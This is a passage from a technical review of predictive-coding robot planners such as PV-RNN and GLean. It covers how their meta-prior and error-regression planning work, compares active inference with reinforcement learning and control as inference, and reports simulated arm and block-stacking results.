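A single plan therefore requires 4,800 generated sequences (50 × 16 × 6).

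The target for step 100 contains no joint angles, yet the search produces a complete arm movement. This is possible because the network has learned images and joint angles together. A correction that brings the right stack into the predicted image also changes the predicted joint angles to match. Jung and colleagues found that the two predictions were highly correlated, and they give this as the reason a goal image is enough.

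The goal image was the last frame of a test recording, so it fixed the exact place of the stack and the final position of the arm as well as the intended order of the colours. A single image cannot express the goal of stacking the cubes anywhere on the table, whereas a preference table can give many outcomes the same high probability. The whole sequence was also planned offline, before the robot moved, so the robot could not revise its plan if a cube slipped.

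### PV-RNN

An initial state that fixes everything suits a scripted task, but not one in which something unpredictable can happen on the way. A network that allows for uncertainty at every step already existed. Ahmadi and Tani (2018), in *A Novel Predictive-Coding-Inspired Variational RNN Model for Online Prediction and Recognition*, called it PV-RNN. Each of its layers contains deterministic units, d, whose values follow from the network's previous state, and stochastic units, z, whose values are random draws from a bell curve. There are ten times as many deterministic units as stochastic ones. At time step t, each layer goes through these stages:

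1. It computes the prior, a mean and standard deviation for z_t, from the deterministic units at the previous step, d_(t−1).
2. If there are observations to explain, it also computes a posterior, from d_(t−1) and an adjustable set of numbers called the adaptive vector, A_t.
3. It draws z_t from the posterior, or from the prior if it is predicting freely.
4. It updates the deterministic units.

The lowest layer then produces the prediction, which in a robot might be the next joint angles.

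In the block-stacking network, the prior is the same for every sequence and applies only to the start, whereas PV-RNN's prior changes from moment to moment. It can be narrow in the middle of a familiar movement, where the next step is nearly certain, and wide at a point where the movement could continue in more than one way.

#### Slow and fast layers

The deterministic units update by the rule

h_t = (1 − 1/τ) h_(t−1) + (1/τ) × (weighted input from d_(t−1), z_t and the neighbouring layers)

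d_t = tanh(h_t)

The function tanh keeps the values between −1 and 1. The time constant τ sets how quickly a layer changes. With τ = 2, a unit keeps half of its previous internal value at each step, so without further input 0.4% would remain after eight steps. With τ = 8, it keeps seven eighths at each step, and 34% would remain.

The lowest layer has the smallest time constant and the highest layer the largest. In one experiment, Ahmadi and Tani trained a three-layer PV-RNN, with time constants of 2, 4 and 8, on hand-drawn circles, figure-eights and triangles whose order followed probabilistic rules. Earlier networks of this type had learned the details of each movement in the fast layer and the order of movements in the slower ones. Ahmadi and Tani think PV-RNN probably predicted the order of the shapes in the same way, though they did not test this by removing a layer.

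#### Errors in place of inputs

PV-RNN never takes observations as inputs, whereas recurrent networks usually do. Instead, every time step of every training sequence has its own adaptive vector. The network generates a sequence, compares it with the recorded one and sends the errors backwards through the layers and time steps, a procedure called backpropagation through time. These errors correct the weights, which all sequences share, and each sequence's own adaptive vectors.

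Errors from step t and all later steps help correct A_t. If a drawing changes from a circle to a triangle at step 50, the vectors shortly before step 50 can come to encode the change. The posterior thus reflects both earlier and later parts of the recording.

Ahmadi and Tani chose this design because the deterministic units in earlier variational recurrent networks received the observations directly. Those units could reproduce a sequence without the stochastic units, which then learned nothing useful. In PV-RNN, information about a particular sequence can reach the deterministic units only through z.

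PV-RNN also differs from predictive coding as a theory of the cortex. Rao and Ballard's model computes an error at every level, whereas PV-RNN compares only its final prediction with the data and sends that error back through the whole hierarchy. Ahmadi and Tani state that their network is not a model of the brain. In a talk abstract published by the University of Hamburg, Tani likewise describes his team's models as analogous to predictive coding and active inference. A robot that works well with PV-RNN is therefore evidence for an engineering method, but little evidence about how neurons work.

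### The meta-prior

PV-RNN minimises a free energy with an adjustable weight, w, on the complexity term:

F = sum over t of { prediction error at t + w KL[q(z_t) || p(z_t | d_(t−1))] }

This weight, the meta-prior w, sets how strongly the posterior is held to the learned prior. Oyama, Sawada and Tani (2026), in *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing*, use the squared error as the prediction error, which makes w easy to relate to precision. In the thermometer example, the squared sensory error had a weight of half its precision. Dividing the whole cost by that weight leaves the squared error unweighted and gives the complexity a weight of 2 divided by the precision, which is w. The value of 0.01 that they used in training therefore corresponds to a sensory precision of 200, and raising w has the same effect as trusting the senses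 less.

Ahmadi and Tani studied the effect of w with a generator that repeatedly produced a 1, a 0, and a random digit that had a 70% probability of being 1. For each of seven values of w, they trained one network on ten sequences of 24 digits. They then gave each network only the first adaptive vector of a training sequence and let it continue from its prior. The table shows four of the seven networks.

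| Meta-prior w | Average step of the first mistake | Variance between repeated runs | Distance (KL) from the pattern frequencies in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.00003 | 5.04 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 0.048 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 0.134 | 1.07 |
| 0.0001 | 8 | 0.172 | 5.61 |

The last column comes from a separate run of 50,000 steps in which the network generated digits freely. The network with the strongest meta-prior memorized the sequences and reproduced them almost perfectly, in nearly the same way each time, but it treated the random digits as if they followed a rule. The network with the weakest meta-prior behaved randomly and got even the predictable digits wrong. Only the network with the intermediate value, 0.025, distinguished the predictable digits from the random ones.

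The formula for the KL divergence between two bell curves explains why:

KL = ln(σ_p/σ_q) + [(μ_p − μ_q)² + σ_q²] / (2σ_p²) − ½

Suppose the random digit in one training sequence is a 1, and the posterior for that step is a narrow bell curve with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1. If the prior has the same standard deviation but a mean of 0, the divergence is 32. Widening the prior to a standard deviation of 0.8 reduces the divergence to about 2.1. A wide prior therefore represents the digit as unpredictable with only a small divergence, and networks with an intermediate w keep the prior wide.

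When w is large, even 2.1 adds a large penalty. The network can remove this penalty by memorising the training sequences, so that the prior's mean is already at 0.8 when the step arrives. Both standard deviations then shrink almost to zero and the network becomes deterministic. When the network with w = 0.1 ran freely, its output still never settled into a cycle. The network had become chaotic, so tiny differences in its state grew over time and made its output look random even though it followed a fixed rule.

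With a very small w, the divergence has little effect on training. The posterior can reproduce the data without relying on the prior, so the prior barely improves and stays close to its random starting values. The network then draws from this prior when it has to predict on its own.

Matsumoto and Tani point out that a heavy weight on the divergence encourages overfitting in PV-RNN, because the prior itself learns and can memorise the data. In other variational models, the prior is usually a fixed bell curve, and a heavy weight prevents overfitting.

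#### When the decision is made

The meta-prior also affects when the network settles on one course of action. Matsumoto and Tani trained networks on hand-drawn paths of 30 steps that forked at about step 10, with equal chances of going left or right. They then started each network 60 times from the first adaptive vector of a path that had gone left. All 60 new paths went left with a strong meta-prior, compared with 70% with an intermediate one and 57% with a weak one.

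In the network with the strong meta-prior, the posterior diverged sharply from the prior at step 2 and very little afterwards, so the choice was made at the start, as it is by design in the block-stacking robot. In the intermediate network, the divergence peaked at step 8 or 9, just before the fork.

#### Choosing a value

There is no formula for choosing a good meta-prior, w. Ahmadi and Tani tried a range of values and kept the best. They also tried to let the network learn w, but training did not converge in their preliminary tests. Matsumoto and Tani also relied on trial and error. In their experiment with a simulated arm that moved blocks, the weak and strong settings differed only by a factor of five, but the arm succeeded much less often with either than with the intermediate setting.

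Oyama and colleagues let a humanoid robot switch between two values while a person moved its arms. The robot averaged its reconstruction error over the last 100 steps. A large average made it likely to switch to the low value, so that the posterior could follow the person more closely, and a small average made it likely to switch back. The low value reduced the robot's errors about what it had just sensed and was associated with better prediction and less physical conflict with the person. But in the least structured of the three tasks, the robot could fit recent movements well and still fail to predict the person's next ones. Oyama and colleagues fixed the two values and the switching rule in advance, so the robot determined only when to switch.

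### Error regression

Each recorded sequence gets its own adaptive vectors during training. For a new sequence, the network finds them by error regression, which sends prediction errors back through the trained network to correct the latent variables, keeping the weights fixed. The block-stacking robot plans with a version of this method that corrects only the initial state.

In PV-RNN, the procedure runs over a window of recent time steps. The adaptive vectors in the window start at zero, the network generates its predictions for these steps, and the errors flow back to correct the vectors. After a number of rounds, the window moves on by one step and the oldest vector stays fixed. In a test with hand-drawn shapes, Ahmadi and Tani used a window of 50 steps and 30 rounds of correction at every step. The network then predicts beyond the window by drawing from its prior. The principle is the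 same as in the thermometer example, but the estimate consists of many numbers spread over time.

The same procedure can control a robot. Fukushima and Tani (2026), in *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots*, had a humanoid robot move ten times a second to the position PV-RNN predicted for the next step. When a tutor pushed the robot's arms, the resulting prediction error changed the latent variables and therefore the movement that followed.

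### GLean's planning objective

Matsumoto and Tani combined PV-RNN with the idea of a target observation in a planning method called GLean (goal-directed latent variable inference). The past provides observations at every step, but a plan concerns the future, for which only the present situation and the goal are available. GLean therefore minimises

F_GLean = error at step 1 + error at step T + w₁ KL[q(z₁) || p(z₁)] + sum from t = 2 to T of w KL[q(z_t) || p(z_t | d_(t−1))]

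The error at a step is the negative log probability that the network gives to the target, averaged over the posterior. Matsumoto and Tani reverse the sign of the objective and maximise it as a lower bound. The first step has a standard normal distribution as its prior and its own weight, w₁, which they set to 0.01 or 0.001. The length T is fixed in advance, and an agent that arrives early is expected to stay still until the end.

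Planning corrects only the adaptive vectors, which all start at zero. The program tries several sets of vectors in parallel and keeps the plan with the best score. For the simulated arm, each plan had 80 steps and took 1,000 rounds of correction. The goal gave coordinates for the gripper and two blocks but no joint angles, which the network had to supply, as in the block-stacking task.

The error terms make the plan begin in the present situation and end at the goal. The KL terms measure how far the plan differs from the patterns the network has learned, so of two plans that both reach the goal, planning favours the one closer to those patterns. The meta-prior sets the balance between the two kinds of term. In the simulation with the forked path, a weak meta-prior brought plans closest to the goal but made them erratic, while a strong one gave smoother plans that tended to miss the goal.

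GLean can correct the latent variables at every step of the plan, whereas Jung and colleagues corrected only those at the first step. This gives the planner more freedom to adjust a movement partway through, for example when the gripper has to close on a block.

### How this differs from expected free energy

Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Extended Active Inference*, contrast GLean with the method of Friston's group. Friston's agent compares candidate policies, whereas GLean gradually improves a single plan by changing the latent variables, then generates the movement from the result.

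Matsumoto and colleagues also call their planning cost expected free energy, but theirs consists of the goal error and the complexity, with no information gain.

Suppose a GLean agent in the maze with the cue has learned from runs in which the treat was sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and its goal is to get the treat. Its stochastic units represent everything that varies between runs, including the rat's choice of arm and the location of the treat. Error regression can therefore settle on a future in which the rat goes left and the treat is there. The penalty for assuming this is about ln 2, or 0.69, before weighting by the meta-prior. A plan that visits the cue first has to make the same assumption, so the objective does not favour visiting it. The agent would consult the cue only if the rat had usually done so in the recorded runs.

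An agent that keeps replanning could notice that it has gone to the wrong arm, but too late if the maze allows only one choice. The missing term does little harm in tasks like block stacking, where the camera shows everything that matters from the start.

### Goals that are not a single observation

Some goals have no final state. For example, a person who goes for a run wants to be running, and a picture of the end of the run would not express that goal. Matsumoto and colleagues therefore extended GLean so that the network predicts, at every time step, which goal the current behaviour serves. The planner then reduces the difference between the predicted and desired goals throughout the plan.

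In their simulation, a goal consisted of a category (reach a position, circle an obstacle clockwise or circle it anticlockwise) and, for reaching, a position. The agent learned from 27 example paths, only two of which were circles. A humanoid robot learned in the same way to place an object somewhere or to lift it up and down repeatedly.

This version, T-GLean, also plans while it acts. Its window covers both past and future. In the past part, error regression fits the latent variables to what the agent has sensed, and in the future part it fits them to the goal. The simulated agent ran 500 rounds of correction at every time step. The network can also infer a goal from an observed movement. Before any movement began, it inferred that the goal was to reach a position, which was by far the most common kind of goal in its training data.

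Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues (2024), in *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action*, replaced the goal image with a sentence, such as "put green on blue". Their network, with PV-RNN as its top layer, learned to predict camera images, joint angles and a short sentence together. To plan, it infers latent variables for which the predicted sentence matches the instruction. Five colours and eight actions gave 40 possible instructions. The network could generate suitable movements for many instructions missing from its training data, and did so best when trained on a wide variety of others.

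A goal given as a sentence avoids the excess detail of a goal image, since "put green on blue" does not specify where on the table to do it. But one plan takes several minutes to compute, and Vijayaraghavan and colleagues tested the plans only as predicted images and joint angles, without running them on a robot. They warn that a one-pixel error in a 64×64 image could put the gripper several centimetres off.

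In both extensions, a goal is an observation only in a loose sense. The network learned to predict the category "circle clockwise" like any other signal, but the designers attached it to the training examples, and the agent does not sense it in the world.

### What the designers supply

A single network learns all its weights by prediction, but the designers provide a good deal else, as in the block-stacking robot.

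| Supplied by the designers | Learned from the recordings | Worked out for each plan |
|---|---|---|
| 300 recordings of successful stacking | Connection weights | The initial state |
| Two streams, an integration network, an attention window and an image memory | Where the window moves and what the memory keeps | Predicted images |
| Goal image and length of the plan | The prior over initial states | Joint angles for the controller |

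The recordings matter most because they came from a program that could already stack cubes. The network had to learn to generate those movements and adapt them to new positions and goals, but it did not have to discover stacking by trial and error. Planning within the movements it has practised helps only if someone has supplied suitable recordings.

Later work has reduced this dependence somewhat. Fukushima and Tani taught their humanoid robot, over ten phases, to pick up an object and put it back. Each phase had a single 65-second episode of tutoring. In one condition, the tutor guided a passive robot through the task. In the other, the robot acted on its own predictions and the tutor intervened when necessary. The robot moved more consistently with the second method and needed less guidance as the phases went on. But the tutor still supplied every correct solution the robot had not yet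 learned, and a tracking program reduced the camera image to the position of the object.

Robots can also generate their own experience instead of learning from taught trajectories. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), they learn actions by exploring out of curiosity, using a combination of active inference and reinforcement learning. Matsumoto and Tani had suggested a related extension of GLean, in which the agent would also choose its own goals, practising those at which it was improving fastest and moving on when progress stalled.

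## Goals as rewards when active inference is seen as reinforcement learning

Friston's group writes a goal as a table of preferred outcomes and Tani's group writes it as a target observation, and neither uses a separate reward signal. Some researchers think these goals are still rewards in a different notation. Beren Millidge, who wrote a doctoral thesis on active inference, concluded in *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024) that it is "essentially isomorphic to RL" (reinforcement learning) and has so far brought no clear practical benefit. The equivalence mostly holds for goals, since a few lines of algebra turn a preference into a reward. The two fields differ more on why an agent should gather information.

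### Reinforcement learning and planning

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, the reward, in each state and tries to collect as much as possible over time. Its policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, whereas a policy in Friston's scheme is usually a fixed sequence of actions. The value V(s) of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards if it acts as well as possible. It obeys the Bellman equation,

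V(s) = max over actions a of E[R(s′) + V(s′) | s, a]

where s′ is the next state and R(s′) is the reward there.

Model-free methods learn by trial and error how much reward each action brings in each state, without predicting what the action will do. Model-based methods plan with a model of how actions change the state. If the agent knows the model and the task has a fixed number of steps, backward induction finds the best policy exactly. It works out the best final action for every state the agent might be in at the last step, uses those results to choose the action one step earlier, and continues back to the present.

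### Control as inference

Control as inference turns the same problem into one of probability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the basic step, which is to add a yes-or-no variable, O, for whether the action at each time step is optimal. A higher reward makes O = 1 more probable. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) gives the formula

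p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp((r(s, a) − c) / τ)

where c is the highest possible reward, so that the probability never exceeds 1, and τ sets how sharply the probability falls as the reward drops. The agent then treats O = 1 as if it had observed it, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which actions it must have taken.

Suppose the rat in the cue maze already knows that the treat is on the left. Its rewards are 1.49 for a treat, 0 for nothing and −2.20 for a shock, and τ is 1. The probability of O = 1 is then 1 for going left, 0.225 for staying and 0.025 for going right. If the three actions were equally likely beforehand, conditioning on O = 1 gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02.

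The rat usually takes the best action but sometimes another. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning produces the same behaviour because it gives the agent extra reward for varying its actions. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that it is equivalent to exact inference when the effects of actions are certain and to variational inference when they are not. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), treating reinforcement learning as inference underlies the algorithms MPO and SAC and lets an agent learn from data that a different policy produced.

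Exact inference goes wrong when outcomes are uncertain. If each arm delivers a treat or a shock with equal probability, the expected reward of entering is −0.35, so an agent that maximises expected reward would stay at the centre. But exact inference gives each arm a probability of 0.41 and staying only 0.18. It averages the exponentials of the rewards, so the good outcome counts for far more than the bad one. Conditioning on O = 1 also raises the rat's predicted probability of a treat in the arm it enters from 0.5 to 0.98.

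The usual remedy is to keep the outcome probabilities at their real values and infer only the actions. The rat then stays with probability 0.42 and enters each arm with probability 0.29.

### Where the goal sits

The rat's goal takes a different form in each framework:

| Framework | Place of the goal | The rat's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | A reward function, separate from the model of the world | Treat 1.49, nothing 0, shock −2.20 |
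| Control as inference | The likelihood of an added variable, O | Treat 1, nothing 0.225, shock 0.025 |
| Active inference (Friston) | A prior over outcomes | Treat 0.80, nothing 0.18, shock 0.02 |
| GLean (Tani) | A target observation at the last step | The sensations of reaching the treat |

The first three rows are the same numbers in different units. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define preferences from a reward by

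C(s) = exp(β R(s)) / (sum of the same expression over all states)

so that ln C(s) = β R(s) − constant. The log-preference is therefore the reward, multiplied by β and shifted. The rewards in the table are the logarithms of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, each raised by 1.71 so that "nothing" scores zero. The number β measures how strongly the agent cares about reward. Doubling it changes the preferences to about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.0006, and as it grows without limit all the probability moves to the treat.

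The constant makes no difference when every plan has the same length, but it matters if the agent can end the episode. Log-preferences are never positive, so each extra step lowers the total reward. A rat that could end the trial by taking a shock, with a reward of −3.91, would prefer that to waiting three steps with nothing, which gives a total of −5.14. With the rewards in the first row, it would wait.

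Active inference has no explicit reward function in its notation, but researchers who test it on standard reinforcement learning tasks commonly give the agent the reward signal as its preferred observation, as Torresan and colleagues point out. Active inference researchers still describe their agents as free of rewards. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), for example, classes active inference as a form of control as inference but adds that it needs no explicit reward function.

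### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa and colleagues worked out when an active inference agent behaves exactly like a reward maximiser. They begin with an agent that sees its state, knows the transition probabilities and the rewards, and has a fixed number of steps. With preferences defined as above, the expected free energy of a plan becomes

G = KL[Q(s) || C(s)] = −β E[R(s)] − H[Q(s)] + constant

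where Q(s) is the agent's prediction of its future states. The agent therefore seeks reward and also seeks variety in its future states, which the entropy H measures.

These aims can conflict. Imagine a machine that gives the rat a treat with probability 0.80, nothing with 0.18 and a shock with 0.02. The machine matches the rat's preferences exactly, so its G is zero. A certain treat has a G of 0.22, and the rat therefore chooses the machine and its occasional shocks. No reward maximiser would do so. If β doubles, the certain treat wins, at 0.05 against 0.17. This is why the theorem of Da Costa and colleagues applies to the limit in which β becomes infinite. In that limit:

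- The standard scheme, which scores fixed sequences of actions, is sure to maximise reward only when the agent plans a single step.
- Sophisticated inference, which works out the best later action for each state the agent might reach, maximises reward over any finite number of steps. It coincides with backward induction.

If several actions are equally good for reward, the agent chooses the one that leaves its future states most varied.

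A small example shows why the standard scheme fails beyond one step. An agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.6 or enter a lift that stops at one of two floors at random. A reward of 1 lies to the left on one floor and to the right on the other. "Lift, then left" and "lift, then right" are each worth 0.5 on average, so a planner that compares fixed sequences takes the 0.6. But the agent will see which floor it is on before it has to turn, so entering the lift is worth 1. The same weakness explains why standard planning does poorly in the Reactivity Maze.

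The theorem extends to agents that cannot see their state directly, provided they infer it exactly. Da Costa and colleagues note that the published version of sophisticated inference generally infers it only approximately, because exact inference takes too much computation, so its success in practice depends on how accurate its beliefs are. The proof also assumes that the agent already knows how the world works, so it does not cover learning.

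The most important condition for interpreting the theorem is that β goes to infinity. In that limit, no amount of information can outweigh even a small loss of reward, so information only breaks ties. The theorem therefore shows that active inference can reproduce optimal control when its most distinctive term, the one that values information, has almost no influence. It does not show that an ordinary agent, with a finite β, maximises reward.

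### Goals as priors or as likelihoods

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, compared the costs that the two frameworks minimise. Leaving out the terms for actions, which are the same in both, the costs for one future step are

Control as inference: −E[ln p(O | s, a)] − E[ln p(o | s)]

Active inference: −E[ln P(o)] − expected information gain

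The first terms both equal minus the expected reward, up to a constant, but the second terms differ. In control as inference, the second term penalises ambiguity, so the agent avoids states in which its observations would be unreliable. Control as inference lacks the other part of the information gain, the entropy of the predicted observations.

In the maze with a perfect cue, nothing is ambiguous. One-step control as inference therefore makes looking at the cue and staying at the centre equally probable, as in Friston's simulated rat without epistemic value. An agent using control as inference still explores by varying its actions at random, whereas active inference directs the agent to the cue.

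The difference comes from where each framework puts the goal. Active inference changes the model's prior over observations so that it gives high probability to the agent's preferred observations. Control as inference leaves the model accurate and adds an optimality variable O to it. Millidge and colleagues also built a hybrid in which the goal changes the likelihood p(o|s) instead of the prior. The information gain then disappears, and the objective becomes identical to that of control as inference in a fully observed world. This exact match holds only for the hybrid, although some writers take the comparison as proof that the two frameworks are equivalent.

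Millidge and colleagues think this is a disadvantage for the active inference agent, because the same predictions have to represent both what is likely and the agent's goals. The objection is stronger for robots with a single prior than for Friston's discrete agent, which represents the two separately.

Millidge later traced the information term to a more general choice of objective. An agent can maximise the expected log-preference, which is ordinary reward maximisation, or it can make the distribution of its outcomes match a desired distribution. Only the second objective produces a drive for information, and it also leads the rat to choose the machine with the occasional shock. He found that expected free energy does not follow from a standard Bayesian treatment of choosing actions, and that earlier derivations were either wrong or circular.

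### Information gain and its rivals

Supporters of active inference regard the information term as its main advantage. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) presents expected free energy as combining two established theories. Bayesian decision theory concerns choosing well under uncertainty, and optimal experimental design concerns choosing the most informative observation. Da Costa and colleagues contrast this with the "ad-hoc" information bonuses that reinforcement learning adds to its rewards.

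Reinforcement learning has several such tools. The simplest is to act at random some of the time. Upper-confidence-bound methods favour options whose payoff is still uncertain. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one possible world from its beliefs and acts as if that world were real, so it tries options in proportion to the chance that they are best. Curiosity methods pay the agent for learning something new. Dividing expected free energy by −β gives, up to a constant,

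expected reward + (1/β) × expected information gain

which is a reward with an information bonus of weight 1/β. Any reinforcement learning agent can use the same bonus. Millidge sees no practical advantage in deriving the bonus from first principles over adding it where a task needs it. The derivation does fix its form, but the designer still chooses β.

Reinforcement learning can also work without a bonus. An agent that can't see the state can treat its belief as the state and plan over how that belief will change. An action's expected reward is then an average over the belief, and a new observation moves the agent to a new belief. The earlier rat that counted only preferences but planned using imagined observations did this, and it looked at the cue first.

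*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) uses this idea to compare the two fields, rewriting active inference as a belief-planning problem whose reward is the log-preference plus the information gain. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the state directly.) The standard active inference agent plans as if it would never update its beliefs along the way, so without the information gain it would assign no value to a cue. The information gain makes up for this, so expected free energy approximates optimal reinforcement learning. Wei's main result is a bound on how much reward the agent loses compared with the best possible planner.

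This gives the information term a practical justification, because adding a bonus takes much less computation than considering every future observation. But the bonus measures how much the agent learns, regardless of whether the knowledge is useful. For the maze rat, the best action without the cue is to stay, at a cost of 1.71, and the best action after seeing the cue has a cost of 0.22. The cue is therefore worth 1.49 to a reward maximiser, but its information gain is only 0.69. Suppose a second cue showed which of two lamps was lit in the next room, which has no bearing on the treat. If the rat's model included the lamps, this cue would also get a bonus of 0.69, although it would be worthless to a reward maximiser. Wei likewise warns that the bonus can distract an agent from its task.

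A bonus for information gain makes more sense if the agent will face other tasks later, since knowledge that is useless now may help then. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes information gain as an objective in itself. Treating it that way is a design choice, and someone writing a reward function can do the same.

### One cost for perception and action

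Active inference is also meant to use a single objective for perceiving and acting. The continuous version that Lanillos and colleagues describe does so, but the discrete agent needs a separate score, G, for planning, and finds good policies by tree search or dynamic programming. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, a paper from within the field, criticises this separation on the ground that policies should emerge from inference if the free-energy principle is right.

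*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) shows how to restore one cost by starting from the free energy of a model whose preferences are proportional to exp(reward) and adding terms that depend on the entropy of particular predictions.

| Terms added to the free energy | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| None | Inference over the whole future, which can assume good luck |
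| A penalty for uncertainty about the agent's own actions | Reward-maximising planning |
| The same penalty, plus a bonus for variety in the next state | Planning that minimises risk |
| All of these, plus a penalty for ambiguity and a bonus for learning about unknown features of the world | Full planning with expected free energy |

The first added term removes the bias towards luck that distorted the rat's choice between the arms. The table puts reward maximisation and active inference in one family, and Nuijten and colleagues state that only the choice of added terms is specific to active inference. They have given perception and planning a common mathematical form, but that form does not determine which terms to add.

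One of their experiments, on the RockSample task, also bears on the dispute over information. An agent on a grid can check rocks from a distance, collect them at a gain or a loss depending on their quality, or leave for a fixed reward. Only the full agent checked any rocks, and it earned 4.01 on average, against 1.00 for every other version. All the versions hold their beliefs about the rocks fixed while planning, so none can foresee that a check would change them. The learning bonus compensates for this, as in Wei's analysis. Since checking raised the average reward fourfold, the best reward-maximising policy must also check rocks, even without a bonus. The experiment therefore shows that the bonus helps a planner that ignores how its beliefs will change, but not that the full agent has an advantage over reinforcement learning as a whole.

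Active inference and reinforcement learning researchers increasingly build similar agents. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) notes that most practical active inference agents learn a world model and plan with it, as model-based reinforcement learning does. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* goes further, using information gain as an internal reward within a reinforcement learning scheme, alongside an external task reward set by the experimenters.

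### Tani's planner and goal-conditioned planning

GLean also has a counterpart in reinforcement learning, the goal-conditioned agent, which receives a target, often an image, and has to reach it. If the agent measures its distance from the target by squared error, its preference is a bell curve centred on the target, and its reward is minus the squared error at the last step. GLean adds a penalty for departing from the movements the network has learned. Control theorists have long studied a similar trade-off, called KL control, in which an agent earns reward but is penalised for departing from a default way of behaving.

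Planners with learned world models can pursue the same kind of target. In the models that Taniguchi and colleagues describe, the next latent state depends on the previous one and on the agent's action. A planner can therefore try many sequences of actions, predict the final image for each and choose the sequence whose image is closest to the target. In another method, a video model generates a video that ends in the goal, and a second model infers the movements that would produce it. GLean is similar but needs no second model, because its network generates images and joint angles together.

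GLean, the network of Matsumoto and Tani, plans by searching over latent variables, and its penalty on these already favours practised movements. A planner that searches over actions needs a further constraint to keep to such movements. But if its model takes actions as a separate input, it can keep the world's behaviour at its real probabilities and choose only the actions, which corrects the bias towards luck. GLean cannot do this, because its latent variables mix what the robot does with what happens to it. When it plans a route to the treat by assuming that the treat is on the left, it makes the same mistake as the lucky rat in control as inference. To avoid this, its designers would have to separate the variables the robot controls from those it does not.

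## How well these agents reach their goals compared with other planners

GLean searches over latent variables, whereas many robot planners search directly over actions. Tani's group has measured the effect of this difference, mostly in simulation, and other researchers have compared active inference agents with reinforcement learning. In all these tests, the agent's designers also ran the comparison, so they chose the task, the rival methods and how carefully to tune each method.

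### Block stacking, 2019

The block-stacking robot of Jung and colleagues plans from random draws of its initial state. To test whether this helps, they built a deterministic version whose initial states had only a mean. Both versions learned from the same 300 recordings and made plans for the 45 test recordings, and they compared each plan with the recorded movement. For images, they used a measure that agrees better with human judgements of similarity than pixel-by-pixel comparison. For joint angles, they used dynamic time warping, which allows one movement to run faster than the other.

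The version with random draws did clearly better on both measures. In one example from the deterministic version, the arm vanished from the predicted video while it was picking up the first block, and the predicted joint angles bore little resemblance to the recorded ones. Jung and colleagues attribute the deterministic version's failures to overfitting. Random draws during training teach the network to produce a sensible movement from a range of nearby initial states, so a search that lands between two trained states is more likely to find a usable movement.

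The planner with random draws generated 4,800 sequences for every plan, while the deterministic one ran 500 rounds of correction without sampling, so part of the first planner's advantage may come from its wider search. Jung and colleagues evaluated only the predicted images and joint angles, and reported no success rate for stacking.

### A simulated arm, 2020

Matsumoto and Tani measured success on a simulated arm with eight joints and a gripper, which had to pick up one of two 5-centimetre blocks and put it on one of two discs of the same width. The positions of the blocks and discs varied from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of about 3 centimetres. The network worked with 17 numbers (the joint angles and the coordinates of the gripper and blocks) and received no camera image.

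GLean learned from 120 recordings that a program made by adapting movements of the real arm. Matsumoto and Tani had it plan ten times for each of 20 new layouts and ran the plans in the simulator. A plan succeeded if the block overlapped the right disc at the end. They compared three settings of GLean's meta-prior with two other planners. One had random variables only at the first step, like the block-stacking robot, and the other was a forward model.

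| Planner | Success | Average distance from the disc's centre (successful plans) | Average deviation from the reference movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLean, weak meta-prior | 51.5% | 1.74 cm | 0.039 |
| GLean, intermediate meta-prior | 86.0% | 1.52 cm | 0.023 |
| GLean, strong meta-prior | 60.5% | 2.02 cm | 0.024 |
| Random variables at the first step only | 68.0% | 2.02 cm | 0.026 |
| Forward model | 0% | none succeeded | 0.150 |

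The last column is on a scale from 0 to 1. By that measure, GLean's plans with the intermediate and strong settings were almost equally good, but their success rates differ by 25 percentage points. The gripper has to close on the block at exactly the right place mid-movement, and a small error there matters far more than elsewhere. With the weak setting, the plans ended closest to the goal in the network's own predictions, but they were less accurate along the way, and the arm failed almost half the time in the simulator.

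GLean scored 18 points higher than the planner with random variables only at the first step, probably because GLean can adjust a movement partway through. This lead depends on the meta-prior, and GLean did worse than the simpler planner with either of the other two settings. Matsumoto and Tani compared the planners using the setting that had done best on the same 20 layouts, which favours GLean somewhat. The ten repetitions capture only the randomness of planning, and another training run could have changed the figures.

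### Why the forward model failed

The forward model was a similar recurrent network without random variables. It took joint angles as input and predicted where the gripper and blocks would go. The planner adjusted the joint angles until the predicted final positions matched the goal, but it never found a plan that worked.

Poor prediction was not the cause. When Matsumoto and Tani gave each network the recorded movement so far and had it predict the next step, the average error was 0.0119 for the forward model, 0.0107 for the network with random variables at the start and 0.0086 for GLean.

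This one-step test covers only movements like those in the training recordings, but a planner can try any sequence of joint angles. In every successful recording, for instance, the block is on the disc when the arm finishes above it. The model may therefore predict that the block will be on the disc whenever the arm finishes there, even if the gripper never picked the block up. A search that only minimizes the predicted final error will exploit such mistakes, whereas GLean's complexity term penalizes such plans.

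The two planners searched spaces of similar size. The forward model's planner chose eight joint angles at each of 80 steps, or 640 numbers. GLean had six latent variables at each step, or 480, each with a mean and a standard deviation to adjust. GLean's success is therefore more likely due to its penalty for unfamiliar movements than to a smaller search space.

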